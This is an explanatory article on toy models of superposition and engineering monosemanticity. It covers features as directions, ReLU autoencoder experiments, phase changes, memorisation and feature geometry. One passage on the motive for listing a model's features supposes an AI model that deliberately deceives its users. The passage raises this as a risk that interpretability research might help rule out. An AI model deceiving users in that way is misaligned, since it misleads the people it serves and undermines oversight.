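# Toy models of superposition and engineering monosemanticity in small neural networks

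## Features, neurons and superposition

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Researchers often find that a layer seems to represent more properties of the input than it has numbers, which they call superposition. A common but uncertain sign of superposition is a unit of the network that responds to several unrelated things. Toy models of superposition are very small networks that researchers train on made-up data, so that they know in advance every property the network could represent. Engineering monosemanticity means training networks whose units each respond to only one property. Most of this work dates from 2022 or later and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's internal computations as well as its outputs.

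### Activations, directions and neurons

To compute each of its outputs, a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, sums the products and adds a learned constant called the bias. Many layers then apply an activation function to the result. Toy models usually use ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A negative bias before a ReLU acts as a threshold, setting weak signals to zero and reducing strong ones. For example, with a bias of −0.2, a weighted sum of 0.1 becomes zero and a weighted sum of 1 becomes 0.8.

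The numbers that a layer produces for one input are its activations. Two activations fix a point in a plane, and m of them fix a point, or vector, in an activation space of m dimensions. Interpretability researchers mostly work on the assumption that features, meaning properties of the input that a network may represent, correspond to directions in this space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, illustrate this with word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction of its own. If feature i has the value xᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the activation vector is the sum

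h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

In a toy model, the features are defined as the coordinates x₁ to xₙ of the synthetic input. What counts as a feature in a large network is less settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions but do not commit to any of them. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the idea that features are directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because there is also good evidence of features that no single direction captures.

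Whether the axes of activation space mean anything depends on what the network does next. The axes of a word embedding have no special meaning, because one could multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and the following weights by its inverse without changing the network's outputs. With ReLU, such a change of axes can alter the outputs, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating the vector by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with this property has a privileged basis, and they use the word neuron only for the axes of such a basis. Features therefore have some reason to line up with neurons, but they need not. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

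### Polysemantic neurons without overlap

Polysemanticity is an observation about a neuron, and superposition is one explanation for it. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the two because researchers and grantmakers often confuse them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

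Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). Each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Before any activation function, the first neuron now holds 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and the second holds 0.71(x₁ + x₂). Each neuron depends on both features, so an experimenter who examined them one at a time would find both polysemantic. Yet the directions are still at right angles. Their overlap is measured by their inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, which is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The inner product of the activation vector with the first direction therefore gives x₁ with no contribution from x₂, and the second direction gives x₂ in the same way, so the rotation loses no information.

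A rotation can repair a polysemantic layer whose features lie along perpendicular directions, because some rotation gives each feature its own axis. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so no rotation can do this for a layer that stores more than m features. The forum post adds that an older line of research on "disentangled" representations nearly always assumes a small number of important variables, and so mostly addresses the easier case. Training can also leave several features in one neuron even when spare neurons are available, which is another reason why, as Barez and colleagues note, polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition.

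A definition therefore has to refer to directions and to what one can read back from them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, set two conditions for a group of features. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero inner product with at least one other direction in the group, and a single decoder must recover every feature in the group to a chosen accuracy. They measure accuracy by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for:

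R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature).

A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means recovery no better than always guessing the average. Without the second condition, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, since any number of arrows can be drawn in a plane. As Shi and colleagues point out, two overlapping features in a layer with spare dimensions can satisfy both conditions, so superposition in the usual, stronger sense also requires more recoverable features than dimensions.

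### Three features in a plane

The smallest case one can draw has three features in two dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use colours as the features in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Red lies along (1, 0), green along (−½, √3/2) and blue along (−½, −√3/2). These are unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other, so each pair has an inner product of −½. One reads the features back by taking the inner product of the stored point with each direction and applying ReLU.

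| Red, green, blue | Stored point | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly at any strength, because the false signals on the other two readings are negative and ReLU sets them to zero. Two features that are active together weaken each other, and the fainter one can disappear. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the stored point is the same as for an input with no features, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

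In general, adding equal amounts of red, green and blue doesn't move the point. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of a dark red (⅓, 0, 0), which lands on the same point as a salmon pink (1, ⅔, ⅔). But if at least one of the three colours is always absent, each point corresponds to exactly one mixture. So in the third and fourth rows of the table, the information about the two active features is still present, but the simple readout fails to extract it. Whether the features can be recovered depends on the decoder as well as on the arrangement of the arrows.

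Interference is the name for the false signal that one feature adds to the readout of another. In the notation of Prieto and colleagues, the reading for feature i is

ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ ),

where the first term is the signal, the sum is the interference and bᵢ is the bias. In the triangle all the interference is negative, so the readout needs no bias. That luck runs out as features multiply, since a space of m dimensions has room for at most 2m directions whose inner products are all zero or negative. Beyond that number some features push up the readings of others, and a small negative bias has to hold those readings below zero, at the price of shrinking the true ones a little. Interference need not be harmful, though. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on records of which words appear in passages of real text and found that the word "December" contributed usefully to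 the reconstruction of "Christmas", because the two tend to occur together.

Storing features this way is worthwhile only if they are sparse, meaning that each has a small activation probability p, the chance that it is nonzero on a given input. Shi and colleagues work this out for two independent on-or-off features that share a single dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. A ReLU readout makes an error only when both are on, which happens with probability p². It then misses both, so the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent gives an error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. (Guessing the neglected feature's average value instead lowers that error to p(1 − p) and moves the break-even point to one third.) For features that are on one time in a hundred, sharing gives an error of 0.0002, compared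 with about 0.01 for neglecting one. The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity, because its R² for each feature approaches 1 as p shrinks, while the best linear readout stays at one half for every p.

Features in superposition can overlap less in high-dimensional spaces than in a plane. Among n unit vectors in m dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring sign, is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is called the Welch bound. For three vectors in a plane the bound is ½, so the triangle is the best possible arrangement. For a thousand vectors in a hundred dimensions it is only about 0.095. The number of directions that can be almost perpendicular, to within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is why superposition seems plausible in layers with thousands of neurons.

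### From word senses to toy models

Doubts that each neuron represents one concept are older than deep learning. Neuroscientists' "grandmother cell", a neuron that would respond only to one's grandmother, began as a joke. Ivanitskiy and colleagues recall that the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

Elhage and colleagues trace superposition in artificial networks back to Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but a standard word embedding gives it only one vector. Arora and colleagues argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with weights that depend on how often each sense occurs. To test this, they picked random pairs of words,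 replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout the text, trained new vectors and compared these with the predicted sums. For ten pairs, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was about 0.9. It stayed above 0.7 even when invented words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

Arora and colleagues also recovered words' senses from the finished vectors. They used sparse coding, which finds a set of directions such that every vector is close to a sum of a few of them. In 300 dimensions they settled on about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, with at most five for any word. Of the five atoms for "tie", one was near "trousers" and "blouse", another near "scoreless" and "replay", and a third near "wires" and "cables". The fifth was near "soprano" and "baritone", a kind of error that they say is common in the last atom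 or two.

Word embeddings have no neurons in the strict sense, and the puzzle about neurons came from research on vision models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing common to all three. Another neuron in the same network detects cars from windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. They reasoned that as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still tell them apart, and the network saves neurons for other purposes. The car example is suggestive because the network had a dedicated car neuron before it mixed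 the feature with others, but nobody could check the explanation against a list of the features that InceptionV1 actually uses.

Individual neurons seem, if anything, harder to interpret in language models. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The forum post cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

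In 2022, Elhage and colleagues unambiguously demonstrated superposition in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. They knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration.

### A list of features that one can check

Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, Olah and colleagues observe, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that one cannot consider separately. Elhage and colleagues add a safety motive. They want grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users. Behavioural tests are poorly suited to this because they can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A complete list of a model's features would at least allow statements about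 all of them. Elhage and colleagues give the example that no feature to do with deception takes part in certain computations. The list would presumably still include such features, because any model that represents the world well will represent deception too. In a network without superposition, and with features aligned to neurons, listing the features would amount to listing the neurons.

In a toy model, the experimenter creates the data and so knows the true features, whereas in a large network there is no known list against which to check a proposed one. The experimenter can see exactly which features the network has stored, which it has dropped and how much they interfere, and can vary p or the number of neurons and watch the result change. However, the data embody assumptions about real features, above all that they are numerous and sparse. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition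 and the mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the geometry and the course of training. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues named two remedies for polysemanticity: train networks that don't have it, or "unfold" a finished network into pure features. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tried the first in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They used small networks and tasks whose useful features they knew, so they could count how many neurons responded to exactly one feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) takes the second approach, which relies on the same sparsity that makes superposition worthwhile. If few features are active at once, one can search for a set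 of directions such that each activation vector can be rebuilt from only a few of them, much as Arora and colleagues did with words. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports a similar decomposition that split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

Decoding a network after training doesn't affect its performance, but it requires finding directions that nobody knows in advance. Training a network without superposition avoids that search. Elhage and colleagues found this easy in their toy models, though it raised the error. They expected the increase to be large in language models, which store information about people whose names appear less than once in a million words or word fragments. They also suggested combining the two approaches by training a network to have somewhat less superposition, which would make it easier to decode.

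## A small autoencoder that stores more features than it has dimensions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in an autoencoder that has one weight matrix and one bias vector and compresses n feature values into m numbers. They varied how often the features were active and checked which ones the network could still reconstruct.

### The data and the two models

Each input x is a list of n independent features. A feature is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Elhage and colleagues made the features sparse and numerous, and assumed that some matter more than others.

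An m × n matrix W compresses the input into the vector h = Wx. Column i of W is the feature direction wᵢ, so h is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's value. The transpose of the same matrix, Wᵀ, reads the features back. Elhage and colleagues compared two versions of the readout:

linear model: x′ = WᵀWx + b

ReLU output model: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The entries of WᵀW are the inner products of the feature directions. The diagonal entries, ‖wᵢ‖², give how strongly each feature reaches its own output, and the off-diagonal entries, wᵢ·wⱼ, give the interference between features. No activation function acts on h, so its axes are not neurons in the strict sense. The experiment studies features that share dimensions and does not yet involve polysemantic neurons.

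Training minimises the weighted squared error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. An error on a feature of importance 0.5 adds half as much to the loss as the same error on a feature of importance 1.

### What happens as features become sparser

The first experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so the last feature had about a thousandth of the importance of the first. Elhage and colleagues measured two quantities for each feature. The length ‖wᵢ‖ is close to 1 if the model stores feature i and close to 0 if it does not. The sum of (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)² over all other features j, where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, measures how much the other features overlap with feature i's direction. The sum is 0 if feature i has a dimension to itself. If it is 1 or more, the other features together can produce as strong a reading along that direction as feature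 i does.

The linear model stored the five most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen, whatever the value of p. Its bias was zero for the stored features and equal to the average value for the dropped ones, which is the best guess when the network has no information about a feature. With dense features (p = 1), the ReLU output model did the same.

As p fell, the ReLU model began to store more features than it had dimensions. Superposition started among the less important features, while the most important kept dimensions of their own. The first features to share a dimension formed antipodal pairs, two features pointing in exactly opposite directions. At still lower p, every feature shared its dimensions with others, some overlaps became positive, and negative biases appeared. A larger model with 80 features, 20 dimensions and Iᵢ = 0.9ⁱ behaved in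 essentially the same way.

A model with five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions illustrates the stages. With dense features, it stores only the two most important, at right angles. At p = 0.2 it stores four, as two antipodal pairs, and at p = 0.1 it stores all five, as a pentagon.

### Why a linear model gains nothing from overlap

Elhage and colleagues adapted a formula from earlier research on linear networks by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. For inputs centred on zero, the loss of the linear model is proportional to

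Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)².

The first sum, which Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit, falls as the model stores more features. The second is the loss from interference. It squares each overlap between features, so negative overlaps add as much loss as positive ones of the same size.

With three equally important features in a plane, storing two at right angles and dropping the third gives a loss of 1. Storing all three as unit vectors at 120 degrees makes the first sum zero, but the six overlap terms of ¼ each add up to 1.5. Shortening the vectors to a squared length of ⅔ reduces the overlap total to ⅔ and raises the first sum to ⅓. The loss is then exactly 1, the same as when one feature is dropped, and no arrangement can do better.

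*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a short proof for any number of equally important features. With A = WᵀW, the loss is proportional to n − tr(2A − A²), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. That trace equals the sum of 2λ − λ² over the eigenvalues λ of A, the factors by which A stretches space along its own axes. Since 2λ − λ² = 1 − (1 − λ)², each eigenvalue contributes at most 1. A has at most m nonzero eigenvalues because it passes everything through m dimensions, so the loss cannot fall below a multiple of n − m. A set of m perpendicular unit vectors reaches that limit.

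Sparsity doesn't change this result. Once the bias accounts for the average values, changing p multiplies the loss of every arrangement by the same factor, so the best arrangement stays the best. When importances differ, the linear model keeps the m most important features. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) note in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* that the problem then reduces to computing principal components, a standard way to find the few directions that capture most of the variation in a dataset.

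### Splitting the loss by the number of active features

With a ReLU at the output, one can see the effect of sparsity by grouping inputs according to how many features are active:

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + pⁿLₙ.

Here Lₖ is the loss on inputs with exactly k active features, summed over every choice of those k features. For 20 features at p = 0.01, about 82% of inputs have no active feature, 16.5% have one, and 1.7% have two or more. At p = 0.1, 61% have two or more. The first two terms therefore describe the model well only when features are very sparse.

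On an empty input, the only possible mistake is a positive output, so L₀ = Σᵢ Iᵢ ReLU(bᵢ)². This term penalises positive biases and leaves negative ones alone. The loss with one active feature is

L₁ = Σᵢ ∫ Iᵢ(xᵢ − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + bᵢ))² dxᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ∫ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ)² dxᵢ,

with each integral running over values of xᵢ from 0 to 1. The two sums again stand for feature benefit and interference, but interference now sits inside a ReLU. As in the triangle of colours, a reading of −½ for an absent feature becomes a correct 0, whereas the linear model would report −½ and incur an error of ¼. A reading of +½ would still cost ¼.

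This explains why antipodal pairs come first. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlaps with one another, and m antipodal pairs reach that limit. Five dimensions can thus hold ten features without any error on inputs with one active feature. Pairs also limit the error when two features are active, because each feature interferes only with its partner, and two of the ten features chosen at random are partners one time in nine.

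In a regular pentagon, each unit vector has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The negative bias reduces the false readings caused by the positive overlaps. Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss when one feature is active at a time. Minimising this loss for a regular pentagon gives a squared length of about 1.37 and a bias of about −0.28. A neighbour at full strength then produces a false reading of 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14, and a neighbour below 0.66 produces none. The longer vectors compensate for the bias only when the signal is strong. A feature with value 1 is reconstructed as 1.09, one with value 0.5 as 0.40, and anything below 0.2 as 0. Storing the fifth feature makes all five less accurate, so it is worthwhile only if dropping it would be worse.

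Other nonlinear functions can also suppress interference. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replaced the ReLU with an odd power such as z³, removed the bias and let feature values be positive or negative. Cubing leaves a signal of 1 unchanged and shrinks interference of 0.1 to 0.001. They proved that, for a power r and very sparse features (p below roughly m⁻ʳ), superposition can reduce the loss by an amount of order pmʳ, compared with pm for perpendicular directions. For ten dimensions (m = 10) and a cubic function (r = 3), that is 1,000p instead of 10p, up to constant factors.

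### Two yes-or-no features in one dimension

An antipodal pair now has loss only when both features are active. For the two on-or-off features of Shi and colleagues, sharing a dimension gives an expected loss of 2p² and dropping one feature gives p, so sharing has the lower loss when p is below ½. With p = 0.1, the four possible inputs contribute to the loss as follows.

| Input | Probability | Squared error if the second feature is dropped | Squared error if the two are opposites |
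|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected error | | 0.10 | 0.02 |

At p = 0.1, sharing has a fifth of the error of dropping a feature. At p = 0.8, sharing has the larger error, 1.28 compared with 0.8 for dropping.

If the second feature has importance I and the first keeps importance 1, the loss is Ip from dropping the second, p from dropping the first, and (1 + I)p² from sharing. Sharing gives the lowest loss when p is below both I/(1 + I) and 1/(1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the model should drop it unless p is below 1/11. If it is ten times as important, the model should drop the first instead, with the same threshold. The range of p that favors sharing is widest when the two features are equally important.

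### Phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues mapped these choices for their own features, which take values between 0 and 1. They trained models with two features and one dimension, varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. A model could drop the second feature, store it in superposition, or give it the dimension and drop the first. They also calculated the loss of three candidate solutions, W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], and marked which had the lowest loss.

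The calculated and trained diagrams agreed in outline. When features were dense, the model kept only the more important one, and when they were sparse and similarly important, it let them share a dimension. In the calculated diagram, each boundary is a line where the losses of two candidate weight arrangements cross. The lowest achievable loss changes smoothly up to this line, where its slope changes abruptly and the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with melting or boiling. They use the term loosely, since in physics a sharp transition strictly requires an infinitely large system.

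For three features and two dimensions, *Toy Models of Superposition* considers four options. With yes-or-no features, dropping the extra feature gives a loss of Ip, and dropping one of the other two gives p. Pairing the extra feature with one of the others in a single dimension gives (1 + I)p², while pairing the other two and giving the extra feature its own dimension gives 2p². An extra feature that matters more than the others should always have its own dimension, because pairing the others or dropping one of them gives a lower loss than making the extra feature share. A less important one should share if p is below I/(1 + I) and be dropped otherwise. The same three outcomes appear as before, but an important feature no longer has to share when p is small.

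The calculation omits the option of arranging all three features as a triangle. For equally important yes-or-no features, a triangle has an expected loss of 1.5p² + 1.5p³, which is less than 2p² whenever p is below ⅓. At p = 0.1, the losses are 0.0165 and 0.02. The boundaries between dropping, sharing and dedicating a dimension are therefore incomplete, because the sharing region contains other competing arrangements.

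### McGrath's exact solution

Comparing a few candidate solutions can also miss one that nobody thought to include. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension, without the bias. His calculation covered every pair of weights and revealed another regime, in which he called the features "confused". When p is high and both features are important, the best weights are nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each, instead of opposite.

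When the two features are equally important and both weights are 1/√2, each output is the average of the features, (x₁ + x₂)/2. This gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4, compared with p²/3 for storing the features as opposites and p/3 for dropping one. The average therefore always beats dropping a feature, and it beats opposites once p exceeds 4/7. When both features are usually active, their average is a reasonable guess for each. This model has no bias, but one with a bias could reach the same error by storing one feature perfectly and outputting the mean of the other. The confused regime is thus more a way to cope with dense data than another form of useful superposition.

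McGrath's solution also corrected the phase diagram. Some of the transitions are gradual, with the best weights changing smoothly as p changes, which explains the blurred area where the three regions meet. The change from opposite to confused features appears to be abrupt. Some settings also have two separate loss minima, and sometimes a much smaller range of starting weights leads to the better one. Training may therefore miss the best arrangement, so an empirical phase diagram partly reflects the training procedure.

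### Replications

Several researchers reproduced results from the experiments before or soon after publication, writing their own code from the written description, so there is little doubt that the network behaves as reported. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced all the plots of the basic results and the phase diagrams, and McGrath also reproduced both sets of experiments. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots of the basic results "with very little fuss". Spencer Becker-Kahn, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, replicated some of the key graphs.

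In the replications, Sachan also found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Marius Hobbhahn, in *More findings on memorization and double descent*, got basically the same results as the original when the biases started at zero, but significantly different results with other starting values. The existence of superposition in this model is robust, but the exact boundaries depend on the activation function and training set-up.

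### Ten thousand features

The same trade-off appears in much larger versions of the model. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU output model on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input. When the model had few dimensions, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The model still stored more features than it had dimensions, but it left some out, which limited the interference among those it stored. As the number of dimensions m grew, the share of features stored rose continuously until the model stored all 10,000.

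Guo and colleagues explain the transition by comparing the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of storing it. Dropping a feature costs an amount proportional to p, however wide the network is. Storing it exposes it to interference from all the other active features. If the directions are spread out evenly, the strength of that interference depends on the number of active features divided by m. When the model stores everything, the loss per feature is approximately proportional to

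(np²/m) · log(1/p).

Doubling p roughly doubles the loss below the transition and roughly quadruples it above. The two-feature case, which compares p with 2p², has the same form. Setting the two losses equal gives a critical number of dimensions proportional to np · log(1/p). For 50 active features out of 10,000 (n = 10,000, p = 0.005), this is about 265, before a constant factor of order one.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved a theorem about the decoder that points to a similar limit. It covers binary features whose directions are nearly evenly spread and overlap only slightly. A ReLU readout with a suitable bias then identifies exactly which features are active, with high probability, as long as the expected number of active features is at most of order m/log n. Storing every feature therefore becomes worthwhile for the model at close to the number of dimensions that a simple threshold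 needs to tell the features apart.

Guo and colleagues also made some features more common than others. The model tended to store the common ones first. Compared with a model trained on equally common features, it needed more dimensions to store them all but had a lower loss. Real features surely differ in frequency, so for a given average number of active features, the equal-frequency formula probably understates how many dimensions a network needs to store every rare one.

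### Too few training examples

All these experiments supplied fresh random inputs throughout training. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead trained the ReLU output model on a fixed set of T examples. The model had only two dimensions for 10,000 equally important features, each active with probability p = 0.001, so about ten were active in each example. They also rescaled every example to the same length, which makes memorising easier.

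With a small training set, the feature directions looked disordered. But when Henighan and colleagues plotted the compressed vectors of the training examples, the vectors formed a regular polygon with T corners. The model had stored the examples in superposition instead of the features. An author's comment on the LessWrong thread *Paper superposition memorization and double descent* explains that this suits the network because a feature that stands for a single example is the sparsest feature possible. Two training examples never occur together in one input, so the model never has to reconstruct both at once.

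With unlimited numerical precision, a polygon could hold any number of perpendicular examples, but neighbouring corners get closer together as more are added. With 30 examples, neighbouring corners are 12 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.98, so the model needs large weights and strongly negative biases to separate them. In the experiments, the weights and biases grew with T, then shrank again in larger training sets.

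With large training sets, from about T = 5,000, the model instead stored five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and mostly left out the other 9,995. At intermediate sizes, the arrangement was hard to interpret, and the loss on new inputs rose before it fell again as T increased. This pattern, in which more data temporarily makes a model worse, is a form of double descent. It appeared in averages over four random training sets for each T, and also in models with more than two dimensions.

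Adam Jermyn reproduced the three regimes, but the features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. In the middle regime, the loss on new inputs reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither Jermyn nor Henighan and colleagues could find the cause of these differences, so the order of the regimes is better established than the dataset sizes at which they occur.

Jermyn then tested two explanations for the change of strategy. The first was that the training penalty on large weights eventually stops the model from separating more examples. Strengthening or weakening that penalty did not move the transition, which counts against this explanation. The second was that the model must be trained on each feature several times, in different combinations, before it can tell the features apart. Jermyn varied p and found that the transition came when each feature had appeared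 roughly ten times, or T ≈ 10/p. Hobbhahn's replication used 1,000 features and p = 0.01, and its transition came ten times earlier than in the original, as this rule predicts. But the replication changed both the number of features and their frequency, so it can't show which one moved the transition. Jermyn's curves also lined up less neatly for models with more dimensions, so frequency may not be the only factor.

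A model can also store training examples and features in the same space. In one of Jermyn's runs, the training set had 30,000 examples, and one of them appeared five times. The model stored that example as one corner of a pentagon and general features as the other four. A feature direction in a trained network may therefore represent a memorised example, even when the directions beside it represent general features.

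## How stored features share dimensions

The fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies depends on whether the feature belongs to an opposite pair, a triangle or a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this fraction feature dimensionality. It helps identify the arrangements in a trained network whose space has too many dimensions to draw.

### Feature dimensionality

The dimensionality of feature i is

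Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Every feature that overlaps feature i makes the denominator larger. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature counts as 0. For unit vectors in regular shapes, the calculation is short.

| Shape | Overlaps with the other features | Denominator | Dimensionality |
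|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | −1/2, twice | 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | −1/3, three times | 1 + 3/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5 | 2/5 |

In each row, the result equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. Lengthening all the vectors in a shape by the same factor does not change the result, so a pentagon whose vectors are slightly longer than 1 still gives 2/5.

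Dimensionality describes only the directions. The formula squares the overlaps, so two features stored along the same direction also get 1/2 each, although no decoder could tell them apart. Shi and colleagues stress that dimensionality doesn't specify a decoder or how accurate the reconstruction is.

### Four hundred features in thirty dimensions

To see which fractions occur in practice, Elhage and colleagues trained a ReLU output model with 30 dimensions on 400 independent features of equal importance. Every feature was active with the same probability p, which they varied from 1 to very small values. They first computed the average number of dimensions per stored feature by dividing 30 by the sum of the squared lengths ‖wᵢ‖², which is roughly the number of stored features. As p fell, this average stayed near 1 for a while and then near 1/2 over a wide range. At 1/2, the model stored about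 60 features in opposite pairs.

Plotting each feature separately revealed more levels. The features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, with the dropped ones at 0. The first four match the shapes in the table. The fifth, 3/8, corresponds to a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees), which holds eight features in three dimensions.

The model split its 30 dimensions into small perpendicular subspaces, each with its own pair, triangle or other shape, so features in different shapes did not overlap. This explains why no cluster appeared at a dimensionality of 3/5, the average for five points spread over an ordinary sphere as a triangular bipyramid. A bipyramid consists of a triangle and an opposite pair on a perpendicular axis, so its features appear at 2/3 and 1/2. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the split helps the model because features in separate subspaces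 cannot interfere with each other, which limits how many false signals can add up on one output.

The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how mutually repelling electrons would arrange themselves on a sphere. To derive the connection, suppose that every stored feature has a vector of length 1, the biases are zero and only one feature is active at a time. The model then reconstructs the active feature perfectly, and the remaining loss from the stored features is proportional to

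Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)².

Minimising this sum means spreading points over a sphere. Electrons on a sphere would repel each other at any distance, but two features stop adding to the loss once their directions are at least 90 degrees apart. Pairs and triangles both bring the sum to zero, so the sum alone doesn't determine which shape forms. That also depends on how many features each shape can hold and on the errors that arise when several features are active together.

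Small differences between features distort these shapes, and larger ones replace them with different shapes. With five features in two dimensions and p = 0.05, the best solution was a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the other four features formed two opposite pairs and the model no longer represented the rare one. The two arrangements have equal loss at that frequency. Training often ended in the arrangement with the higher loss, so Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the best result. They thought the geometry was almost "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was partly specific to their model.

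### Jumps during training

Features sometimes reach their final arrangement in sudden jumps. Elhage and colleagues followed one model in which every feature ended in an opposite pair. During training, the dimensionality of some features jumped from one value to another, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these.

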